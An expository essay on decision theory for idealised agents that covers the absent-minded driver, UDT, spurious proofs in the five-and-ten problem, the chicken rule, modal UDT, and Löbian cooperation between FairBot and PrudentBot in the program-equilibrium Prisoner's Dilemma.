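In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry denied that there was any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognizing that he would reason the same way there.

Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5, so his two options are worth:

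- **Leaving:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- **Continuing:** 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the options are equally good, he loses nothing by choosing between them at random with the planned probabilities. The driver who preferred p = 1/3 thought he was changing what he would do at this exit and at any later one, so he expected 1.8.

It may still seem odd that the plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit he was certain to reach. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains a similar shift with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, so in the bar the chance of passing both is 1/4. At an exit the passenger thinks it is 1/3, because she sees more exits on longer trips. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits is therefore a bad buy in the bar and a good buy at an exit. She isn't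 being inconsistent, because even in the bar she can see that buying a ticket at every exit gains $5 on average, since she buys more tickets on the trips that may win.

In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein had done the calculation with the driver's choice at the other exit held fixed, but they regarded this as only one reasonable way to model him. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a driver should think a change he makes now is a one-off, when he will face the same situation later. They also described a driver who follows a computer program and can control his later behaviour by replacing it, at any exit, with one that continues with some other fixed probability. If the new program continues with probability 1/3, switching seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

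UDT would treat the chance to switch as part of the strategy. A driver who switches whenever he can will switch at the first exit and then average 1, while one who never switches averages 4/3. UDT agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein that the driver's reasoning determines what he does at both exits, but it doesn't combine this with a belief about his location that assumes he behaved differently before.

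The method of Aumann and colleagues also needs randomness. Dai pointed out that if the driver must either always leave or always continue, then whichever he plans, the other looks better when he judges it at an exit. If he always continues, leaving looks better because its expected payoff is 2, compared with 1 for continuing. If he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, and continuing looks better because he would leave at the next. Comparing whole plans still gives an answer, which is to always continue, since that yields 1 and always leaving yields 0.

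Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes removing the difficulty by describing the problem so that no one faces the same choice twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to reach the highway first. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. Piccione and Rubinstein note another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The real driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

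### Why the best plan passes the test at each exit

The agreement between the bar and the exit holds for other payoffs too. Jessica Taylor proved a general result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). Her agents remember nothing and respond only to what they currently observe. When an observation could come from several situations, the agent weighs each situation by how often it expects to be in it, as thirders do. This way of counting is called the self-indication assumption, the "SIA" in the title. The agent then compares its actions as CDT would, keeping its choices on all other occasions fixed. Taylor showed that the best strategy always passes this test.

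The driver's case shows why. He reaches the first exit once per trip, and continuing there instead of leaving gains him 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. He reaches the second exit p times per trip on average, and continuing there costs him 3. The total is

$$1 \times (4 - 3p) + p \times (-3) = 4 - 6p$$

which is exactly the slope of the plan's value. If continuing looked better at an exit, a slightly higher p would improve the plan, and if leaving looked better, a slightly lower p would. At the best plan neither can be true.

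Taylor's result also covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, because the copy's choice then counts as another instance of the same decision. She didn't know how to extend it to cases where the connection is purely logical.

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) makes a related point about separate players. If they all have the same utility function, a set of strategies that maximizes it is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching strategies would raise everyone's utility above the maximum. This doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its players value the outcomes differently.

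### An equilibrium worth half as much

A game from the discussion of that post shows that the reverse does not hold. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and each has two buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons.

The best strategy is for both players to press button 2, and this is an equilibrium. Both pressing button 1 is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to press button 1 would get nothing by pressing button 2. In a third equilibrium, each presses button 1 with probability 2/3. Either button then has an expected payoff of about $67, so neither player has a reason to change. If Alice and Bob judge only their own next move, their calculation doesn't show that they could both have $200.

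Piccione and Rubinstein had found the same problem for a single person who forgets his first move before making his second. No change to either move alone would improve his strategy, but changing both would. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a 2026 paper, shows that finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is equivalent to maximizing a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, and that any polynomial can arise from some such problem. The driver's polynomial has a single peak, but others have many, and an agent that only makes small improvements may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

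The two standards sometimes coincide. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a person receiving offers can't tell how long the bargaining has gone on, so he faces a version of the driver's problem with a random element. In this game, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium when judged at each offer if and only if it is one when judged in advance. An analyst can therefore study the strategies as a plan made in advance and ignore the bargainer's beliefs about how much time has passed.

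Commenters on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* disagreed about whether UDT 1.1, which ranks whole strategies, is mainly a way to choose the best equilibrium. One side pointed out that a proof-searching UDT 1.0 agent can already win $200 in the button game if both players run it on the same input, because it can prove what follows if every copy with that input presses button 2. On this view, UDT 1.1 is needed to reach an equilibrium at all when the players' inputs differ. The other side replied that an agent relying on probabilities might not believe that its choices match the other player's, so it could end up in the $100 equilibrium. Both sides seem right, the first about agents that search for proofs and the second about agents that rely on probabilities.

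### A predictor picked at random

An agent that ranks strategies in advance must also decide how far in advance to rank them. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a LessWrong post, Omega picks a program at random from an enormous but finite set. It runs this program on the program's own number, written twice. If the program answers "one box", Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player is also a program from the set. It receives its own number and the number of the program that Omega picked, and then takes one box or two as usual.

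Suppose the two numbers match. Omega has then run the player's own code on the very input the player now has, so one-boxing should yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $1,000. A programmer deciding in advance which player to write sees it differently. Let program M take one box when the numbers match and two boxes otherwise, and let program T always take two. Their winnings are:

| Omega picks | M wins | T wins |
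|---|---|---|
| M | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| T | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other program | the same as T | the same as M |

T never does worse than M, and it does $1,000 better if Omega picks M. The programmer should therefore write T, even though T gets only $1,000 when the numbers match.

The average advantage is $1,000 divided by the number of programs, and one commenter complained that the puzzle was about an unimaginably small sum. Another commenter made the effect easier to see by reducing the set to two programs. In that version, the player b has an "evil twin" c, which does the opposite of b when the numbers match. Both take two boxes when the numbers differ.

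- **If b one-boxes on a match,** it wins $1,000,000 when Omega picks b. When Omega picks c, the opaque box is empty and b wins $1,000. The average is $500,500.
- **If b two-boxes on a match,** it wins $1,000 when Omega picks b. When Omega picks c, the box is full and b wins $1,001,000. The average is $501,000.

Since the twin's answer depends on b's, b can reach the programmer's conclusion by itself if it reasons before looking at the second number. Once it sees a match, it knows that Omega didn't pick the twin. If it then updates, it should take one box.

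This is dynamic inconsistency again, but the post presents it as stranger than counterfactual mugging because the usual arguments for UDT no longer lead to the same choice. An agent that does whatever it would have committed to in advance takes two boxes. An agent that thinks of itself as controlling every copy of its code takes one, and so does an agent that suspects it is the program Omega is running to fill the box. A commenter observed that UDT 1.1 makes the choice the programmer prefers.

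Before the numbers are known, the choice can also be judged from standpoints other than the programmer's. The programmer already knows which program will play and cares only about what that program wins. A commenter considered an agent that instead cares equally about every program's winnings. It should take one box on a match, because if Omega picks it, its answer puts $1,000,000 in the box for whichever program is playing. Someone who thought they were equally likely to turn out to be any of the programs would have the same reason to one-box. UDT 1.1 tells the agent to choose its strategy before using its input, but whoever specifies the prior must decide whether b's own identity counts as part of that input.

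## Five dollars or ten: how an agent can prove itself into the worse choice

The problems so far all involved a predictor, a copy of the agent or a gap in its memory. The five-and-ten problem has none of these. An agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5
```

The agent has the code of both programs and should take the $10. But an agent that searches for proofs about its own choice can take the $5, even though every theorem it relies on is true.

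The problem arises because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, it also proves that taking the $10 leads to a utility of 0. An agent that finds this second theorem takes the $5, which makes the theorem true. This is a *spurious proof*, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad consequence, which holds only because finding it stops the agent from taking the action.

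### The proof, line by line

Benson-Tilsen shows how Löb's theorem can let PA prove that the agent won't take the $10. Suppose that for each action the agent tests possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first u for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. For the $5 it tests a utility of 5 first, and for the $10 it tests 0 first. Write A and U for the outputs of the two programs, and □ for "PA proves".

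1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of U().
2. PA proves □(A = 5 → U = 5), because it can check the proof in line 1.
3. PA proves that the agent stores 5 for taking the $5, since this is the first utility it tests.
4. Now suppose, inside PA, that □(A = 5).
5. Then □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
6. Then □(A = 10 → U = 0), because the "if" part is provably false.
7. Then the agent stores 0 for taking the $10, since this is the first utility it tests.
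8. Then the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

Line 9 no longer depends on the supposition in line 4, so PA proves outright that the agent takes the $5. Since PA proves only true things, the agent does take it. PA also proves the sensible theorem that taking the $10 leads to 10, but the agent stops testing utilities for that action before it reaches 10.

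Lines 3 and 7 depend on the search order. Knowing that a proof exists isn't enough, because the agent might find a different theorem about the same action first. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps can't be available for every agent. If they were, one could swap the two actions and prove A = 10 in the same way, and PA would be inconsistent.

### A searcher that chooses what to prove

Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Slepnev turned the worry into a program in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). He split the agent in two, so that a program Q searches for a proof and A only checks it:

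```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
       A(Q()) == a implies U() == u, and
       A(Q()) != a implies U() <= u:
        return a
    otherwise, choose in some other way
```

The check looks strict, because A accepts a proof only if it establishes both what an action leads to and that no other action leads to anything better. Q is a separate program because a proof can't be long enough to quote itself in full, but it can refer to the program that produces it.

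Let X be the statement "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". The second half looks false, because the code returns 10 for any action other than 1. Slepnev wrote Q to go through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X.

- Suppose that PA proves X. Then Q finds a proof, A accepts it and returns 1, and U() returns 5.
- X is then true. Its first half is plainly true, and its second half has a false "if" part.
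- PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X".
- By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So Q finds its proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't rely on a proof searcher or mathematical intuition module merely because it returns only valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead the agent to any action.

This can happen even if nobody designed the searcher maliciously. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it returns 10. The ordinary proof that this branch pays 10 must follow the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore the branch and stays about as short as before. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs might find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action, so a good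 choice isn't evidence of good reasoning.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this problem if its limit on proof length is high enough, but a limit that is too low could allow a spurious proof and exclude the ordinary one. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit "a magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone.

One reader of that post suggested rejecting an implication as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part or prove its "then" part. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another reader proposed reasoning as though every agent had a tiny chance of being swapped for one that acts at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev agreed that this handles Newcomb's problem if the predictor's copy and the agent always get swapped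 together, but he thought that was too much to assume. If the swaps are independent, a random change in the agent's choice doesn't change the prediction, which makes two-boxing look attractive.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 repair, which he credited to Nesov and himself, prevents PA from proving anything about which actions the agent won't take. The agent has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. No real program can do this for every case. The agent uses the oracle only to ask whether PA proves a statement, which amounts to asking whether a search for a proof would ever stop. There is no length limit, and the order of the search no longer matters. The agent works in three steps:

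1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Nesov worked out in April 2011 as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev later called it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

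Two lemmas show that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The world program is essentially the same as Slepnev's earlier one, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves both A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. These implications follow from the code of U() alone.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, meaning everything it proves is true, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would imply two different utilities for one-boxing, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would then stop at step 1 and return an action that PA had proved it would not return, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other number.

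By Lemma 2, the agent passes step 1 without acting. In step 2 it finds the utilities 1,000,000 and 1,000, and in step 3 it returns 1. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds 5 and 10 and takes the $10. The nine-line proof fails at line 7, because an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 no longer compares utilities.

Slepnev first wrote that a wrong value would make PA inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Unlike an ordinary program, this agent uses answers from the oracle, and when the oracle answers that no proof exists, PA can't always prove that the answer is correct. PA could therefore prove that the agent won't do something it actually does, and still be consistent.

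As with Slepnev's earlier agent, only someone reasoning outside PA who trusts it can complete this argument, because PA can't prove its own soundness. Slepnev thought the new agent's main benefit was a clear standard of optimal choice, since the agent takes an action whenever PA proves it best.

The standard doesn't cover every problem. A commenter suggested that, instead of giving up, the agent could treat any action with no provable utility as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal, because such cases often come up when several agents with different interests interact, and he had no good solution for those.

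### Why the other search orders fail

Benson-Tilsen studied agents without the chicken rule that have an oracle and know their own search order, as in the nine-line proof. He assumes that utility depends only on which action the agent takes, and that PA can prove what each action leads to. He then shows that one can predict the agent's choice knowing only each action's real utility and the first utility the agent tests for that action.

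One action *dominates* another if its real utility and its first-tested utility are both higher than the other's first-tested utility. The agent always takes the one action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates. In the example above, taking the $5 has a real and a first-tested utility of 5, while taking the $10 has a first-tested utility of 0. The agent therefore takes the $5, and would do so even if the other choice were really worth a million.

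Even a tie-breaking rule can decide the outcome. Suppose the agent tests 0 first for both actions. If it breaks ties in favour of the $5, it proves that it won't take the $10, stores 0 as the utility of taking the $10, and takes the $5. If it breaks ties in favour of the $10, it proves that it won't take the $5 and takes the $10, which is the right choice but again results from a spurious proof.

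The only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs, starts with the highest possible utility for every action. If there is no highest one, it starts with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any number. Suppose PA proved that such an agent won't take some action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to ∞, and the agent would take an action with ∞ recorded for it, although PA had proved that it wouldn't. If PA is sound, this never happens, so testing the highest utility first has the same effect as the chicken rule. With any lower starting point, some action can be dominated by one that is really worth less.

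Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also thought it was unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule "a hack". The rule removes one contradiction, but it doesn't provide a way to construct the situation in which an agent that takes the $5 takes the $10 instead.

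### Worlds with false proofs in them

Fallenstein worked out what the repaired agent uses for that situation. A *model* of PA is any collection of objects in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the standard model. Non-standard models also contain extra numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in all of PA's models.

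PA encodes proofs as numbers, so in a non-standard model one of the extra numbers can count as a proof of a statement that has no real proof. For example, PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so there must be a model in which some extra number counts as a proof of 0 = 1.

The oracle agent's test, whether PA proves A() = a → U() = u, therefore amounts to checking whether U() returns u in every model in which A() returns a. The chicken rule ensures that there is at least one such model for each action. In the standard model of the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $10. It takes the $5 in some other models, but only because an extra number in each of them passes for a proof that it won't, which triggers the chicken rule. These models alone determine what the agent concludes would follow from taking the $5.

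In the five-and-ten problem this does no harm, because U() pays 5 in those worlds too. Fallenstein then found a problem in which it does:

- Action 2 always pays $5.
- Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. In that case it pays nothing.

If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets $10, because PA can't have proved that the agent doesn't take it. A program that simply returns 1 therefore gets $10, but the oracle agent takes action 2. Let Y be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't".

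- Suppose that PA proves Y. It then also proves that action 1 leads to $0, and it can always prove that action 2 leads to $5.
- An agent that reached step 3 would compare these amounts and take action 2. So if the agent takes action 1, it does so in step 1, because PA proves that it won't. That is what Y asserts.
- PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves Y.

The agent therefore finds a utility of 0 for action 1 and takes the $5. It has exactly one provable utility for each action, so nothing in its calculation shows that anything is wrong.

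The same sort of mistake can occur without a chicken rule. In *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so leads to 10, which means proving that PA is consistent if the agent takes action 1. If the agent does take action 1, that proof must exist, and PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1. PA would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 would have paid 10.

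This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that action 1 leads to 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA is consistent, and most people would judge that action 1 would have paid 10. In this example, what PA proves from the premise that the agent takes action 1 differs from what would intuitively have happened if it had.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated the theory without programs or oracles. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, starts with an offer of chocolate. The agent and the world are both statements of arithmetic. A is true if the agent answers "yes", and U is true if it gets the chocolate. The agent answers "yes" if it can prove that doing so leads to chocolate, and "no" otherwise:

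$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \rightarrow U)$$

If "yes" brings chocolate, then U ↔ A. The statement inside the box becomes A → A, which PA proves, so A is true and the agent gets the chocolate.

If "no" brings chocolate instead, then U ↔ ¬A. The statement inside the box now amounts to ¬A, so the agent says "yes" only if PA proves that it won't. The solution is A ↔ □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so the agent says "yes" only if PA is inconsistent. Otherwise, it says "no" and again gets the chocolate.

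Modal UDT extends this to any finite number of actions and outcomes. It uses the best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein, checking the actions in a fixed order for each outcome. If no action provably leads to any outcome, it returns a default action.

An "action" here can be a whole strategy. Slepnev considers a version of the absent-minded driver who sees a coin toss at each exit and cares only about getting home. One statement describes what the driver does on heads and another what he does on tails. He looks for the pair of choices that provably gets him home in the most of the four possible toss sequences. He does best by continuing on one face and exiting on the other, which gets him home in one of the four.

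The word "modal" comes from provability logic, or GL, which adds only the box to ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a tool for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement of that form. But GL is far simpler than PA. It is *decidable*, meaning a computer can determine for any formula whether GL proves it, which no program can do for PA.

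The definition of A refers to A, but only inside a box. By a theorem of GL, any definition with this property has a solution that doesn't mention A, and a program can compute it. The solution is built from statements such as □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") and □□⊥ ("PA proves that PA is inconsistent"), which are all false if PA is sound. A computer can therefore work out, without an oracle, what modal UDT does in any problem that GL can express.

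Modal UDT also needs no separate chicken rule, because it considers the best outcome first. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts by looking for an action that provably leads to $10.

- **If it checks the $5 first,** the test succeeds only if PA proves that the agent won't take the $5. The agent would then take it, as under the chicken rule. If PA is sound, the test fails, and the agent goes on to the $10 and takes it.
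- **If it checks the $10 first,** the test succeeds immediately. PA can prove that the agent takes the $10, so it can also prove that taking the $5 leads to anything at all. These spurious proofs do no harm, because the agent has already secured the best outcome.

*Third-person counterfactuals* takes account of the second case. It calls a problem sufficiently informative if PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, or if PA proves that some action leads to the best outcome. Modal UDT is optimal in every such problem if optimality is judged by the outcomes PA assigns to the actions. By that standard, it is also optimal in Fallenstein's problem with the false proof, even though it makes the same mistake as the oracle agent and gets $5 instead of $10.

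### A guarantee for fair problems

In January 2015 Fallenstein proved a result that compares modal UDT with other agents instead of with PA's opinion of its actions. It covers problems that are *provably extensional*. Write a and b for the choices of any two agents, and P(a) and P(b) for the outcomes they get. The condition is

$$GL \vdash (a \leftrightarrow b) \rightarrow \big(P(a) \leftrightarrow P(b)\big)$$

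In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they reached their decisions, and this is provable. The theorem is:

For every provably extensional problem that GL can express, there is a true statement φ such that, if modal UDT searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, it gets the best outcome available to any agent.

Modal UDT may need "PA is consistent" as an axiom in addition to those of PA. Suppose action 1 is the right choice if PA is consistent, and action 2 is right otherwise. PA can't prove which outcome either action leads to, so modal UDT using only PA takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. With the extra axiom, modal UDT can prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome.

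In the general proof, φ lists the outcome that each action actually leads to. Let i* be the first action that leads to the best available outcome. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove what i* leads to, so its search ends there at the latest. If the search ended earlier, with some other action and outcome, the agent would take that action and, because the axioms are true, get that outcome. But no action leads to a better outcome than i* does, and no earlier action leads to one as good, so the search can't end earlier.

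It may look as though φ simply tells the agent the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later showed that this isn't necessary. An axiom of the following form is always enough, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row:

$$\neg\Box^n\bot$$

With n = 1 the axiom is that PA is consistent, and with n = 2 it is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. These axioms contain nothing about the problem, and for any given problem every sufficiently large n works. Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares proved a version for agents with a limit on proof length.

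Another version compares modal UDT with a particular rival. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's formal system can prove what the rival would choose and what outcome the rival would get. The agent only needs to know enough to imitate or beat that rival, even if it doesn't know the best possible outcome.

### Evil problems

No single agent can be the best in every fair problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued this in words, and Fallenstein gave it a proof in provability logic. Take any modal decision theory T, modal UDT included. T's *evil* problem works as follows:

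1. Work out which action T would take in this very problem.
2. Give the second-best outcome to any agent that takes that action.
3. Give the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one.

T always gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that takes another action gets the best. Yet the problem is provably extensional, because the outcome depends only on which action the player takes. T's choice is a fixed fact about the problem, the same for every player.

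This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, in which we fix the problem first and then choose axioms strong enough for it. We build an evil problem for a particular agent, whose axioms are already fixed.

With two actions and payoffs of $10 and $5, one can calculate how much the agent needs beyond PA. Modal UDT using PA alone takes action 1, its first option, and gets $5. PA can't prove that the agent does this. It proves only that the agent takes action 1 unless PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. A second modal UDT agent, with the axiom that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, can rule out that exception. It proves that the first agent takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets $10. There is also an evil problem for the second agent.

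How bad this is for T depends on the comparison. Another agent in T's place could get the best outcome. But if T itself had chosen differently, it would still have got the second-best outcome, because the problem penalizes whatever T chooses. Fallenstein thought that evil problems look much less worrying under the second comparison. The other agent also has an advantage in information, since it acts on a fact about T that T can't establish in time to use.

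### Payoffs that depend on what PA can prove

The optimality theorem assumes that the world program only runs the agent, so it doesn't cover worlds that reason about the agent, as a human predictor or another agent would. Fallenstein's false-proof problem involves such a world, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent's choice.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it can prove in PA that the agent will one-box. Researchers wrote a program to calculate modal UDT's choices, and in this problem the agent took its default action, whatever that was. This contradicted their earlier whiteboard proof, but they found a mistake in that proof and then proved that the program was right. An agent that takes its default action has found nothing in its search to act on, so whether it one-boxes here depends on which default its programmer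 chose.

Stronger axioms don't always help in such cases. For some pairs of these problems, no modal decision theory gets the best outcome in both. Even a predictor with a stronger formal system than the agent's can't always predict the agent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives an example in which a variant called escalating modal UDT does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

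The theorems also cover only agents that reason by proof. Benson-Tilsen considered an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and evaluates each strategy by conditioning on the statement that its program follows that strategy. If the agent knows enough about its own beliefs, it may be certain that it won't follow some strategy, and conditioning on following it then requires dividing by zero. This is a form of the five-and-ten problem, and EDT has the same difficulty.

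The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. In a framework for such probabilities by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Benson-Tilsen took this as some evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs must limit what it knows about itself. He saw it as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, for agents that haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply.

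## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

Modal UDT's optimality theorem doesn't cover worlds that reason about the agent. The simplest such world contains one other agent with goals of its own, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

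CDT tells both players to defect, so they get 1 each.

Suppose B is an exact copy of A and neither takes any input. The world program then calls A() twice, and its code yields short proofs in PA that A() = C implies a utility of 3 and that A() = D implies a utility of 1. A proof-searching agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Even if B isn't a copy, any proof that A() = B() rules out the cells with 4 and 0, just as a proof that agent2() == agent() ruled out $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem.

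In the 1960s, long before UDT, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard compared such players to two good students doing the same sum, who must get the same answer. But this assumes that the other player reasons in the same way. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can check this by reading each other's source code before choosing.

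### Cooperating only with identical code

In this version, each player submits a program. Program A's move is A(B), its output when given B's code, and program B's move is B(A). The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this equilibrium concept in 2004.

Always defecting is still an equilibrium, but there are now others. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Slepnev's post *loebian cooperation version 2* gives this argument as its first theorem.

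McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) each found this solution before Tennenholtz. As LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee used a formula from the theory of computation. The two programs follow the same rule, but each would defect against the other because their code differs. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of every one in advance.

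Running the opponent's code to see what it does fails for another reason. If both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and neither ever returns an answer.

### Proving that both outputs are equal

Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) starts from a rule of Yudkowsky's: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Slepnev turned it into a program:

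```
def A():
    if some proof up to the length limit shows that A() == B():
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

B is a similar program, but it may use a different formal system and limit. Slepnev thought the two would cooperate. He warned that his proof might be wrong because he had been studying the subject for only four days.

He posted the proof on LessWrong's wiki under the user name Cousin it. A statement is jointly provable if both programs' proof systems prove it within their limits. If A() == B() is jointly provable, both programs find a proof and return C, so A() == B() is true. Each system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. The argument behind Löb's theorem also works for joint provability, so both systems prove A() == B(), and both programs cooperate.

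A defects against a program that always defects. If A cooperated, it would have found a proof that its output equals its opponent's, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A reader thought the rule broke down here, because both programs defect and equal outputs seem to require A to cooperate. But the rule requires A to prove that the outputs are equal. A can't do so by this argument, which assumes that A's formal system proves only true things, because A can't prove that assumption.

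Against a program that always cooperates, A also cooperates, although it could have gotten 4 by defecting. A commenter suggested checking the possible outcomes from best to worst. A would first look for a proof that it defects while B cooperates and, if that failed, look for a proof that both cooperate. But a proof of cooperation must show that the earlier search fails, and no consistent system can prove in general that it lacks a proof of something. Other commenters suggested giving the later search a much longer limit, or an axiom stating that the earlier search had failed.

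### FairBot and PrudentBot

The 2014 paper uses a simpler test. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

Two FairBots would follow their rule if both cooperated and, it seems, if both defected. Löb's theorem settles which they do. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Q be "the second cooperates with the first".

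1. PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P, from the code of the two programs.
2. Therefore PA proves (□P ∧ □Q) → (P ∧ Q).
3. PA proves □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. Therefore PA proves □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P ∧ Q.

Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. This is known as Löbian cooperation, a result Barasz and colleagues credit to Slepnev. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to derive a program equilibrium in which both players submit FairBot.

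The derivation never uses the fact that the two programs are copies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that FairBots reason about each other's behaviour rather than syntax. They can be written in different languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems. A FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and one that assumes PA is inconsistent still cooperate, because both accept everything that PA proves.

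FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue. In their example, a person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect his friends. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the person should spread the virus just because it hasn't put him in hospital.

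PrudentBot gets the extra payoff. It cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

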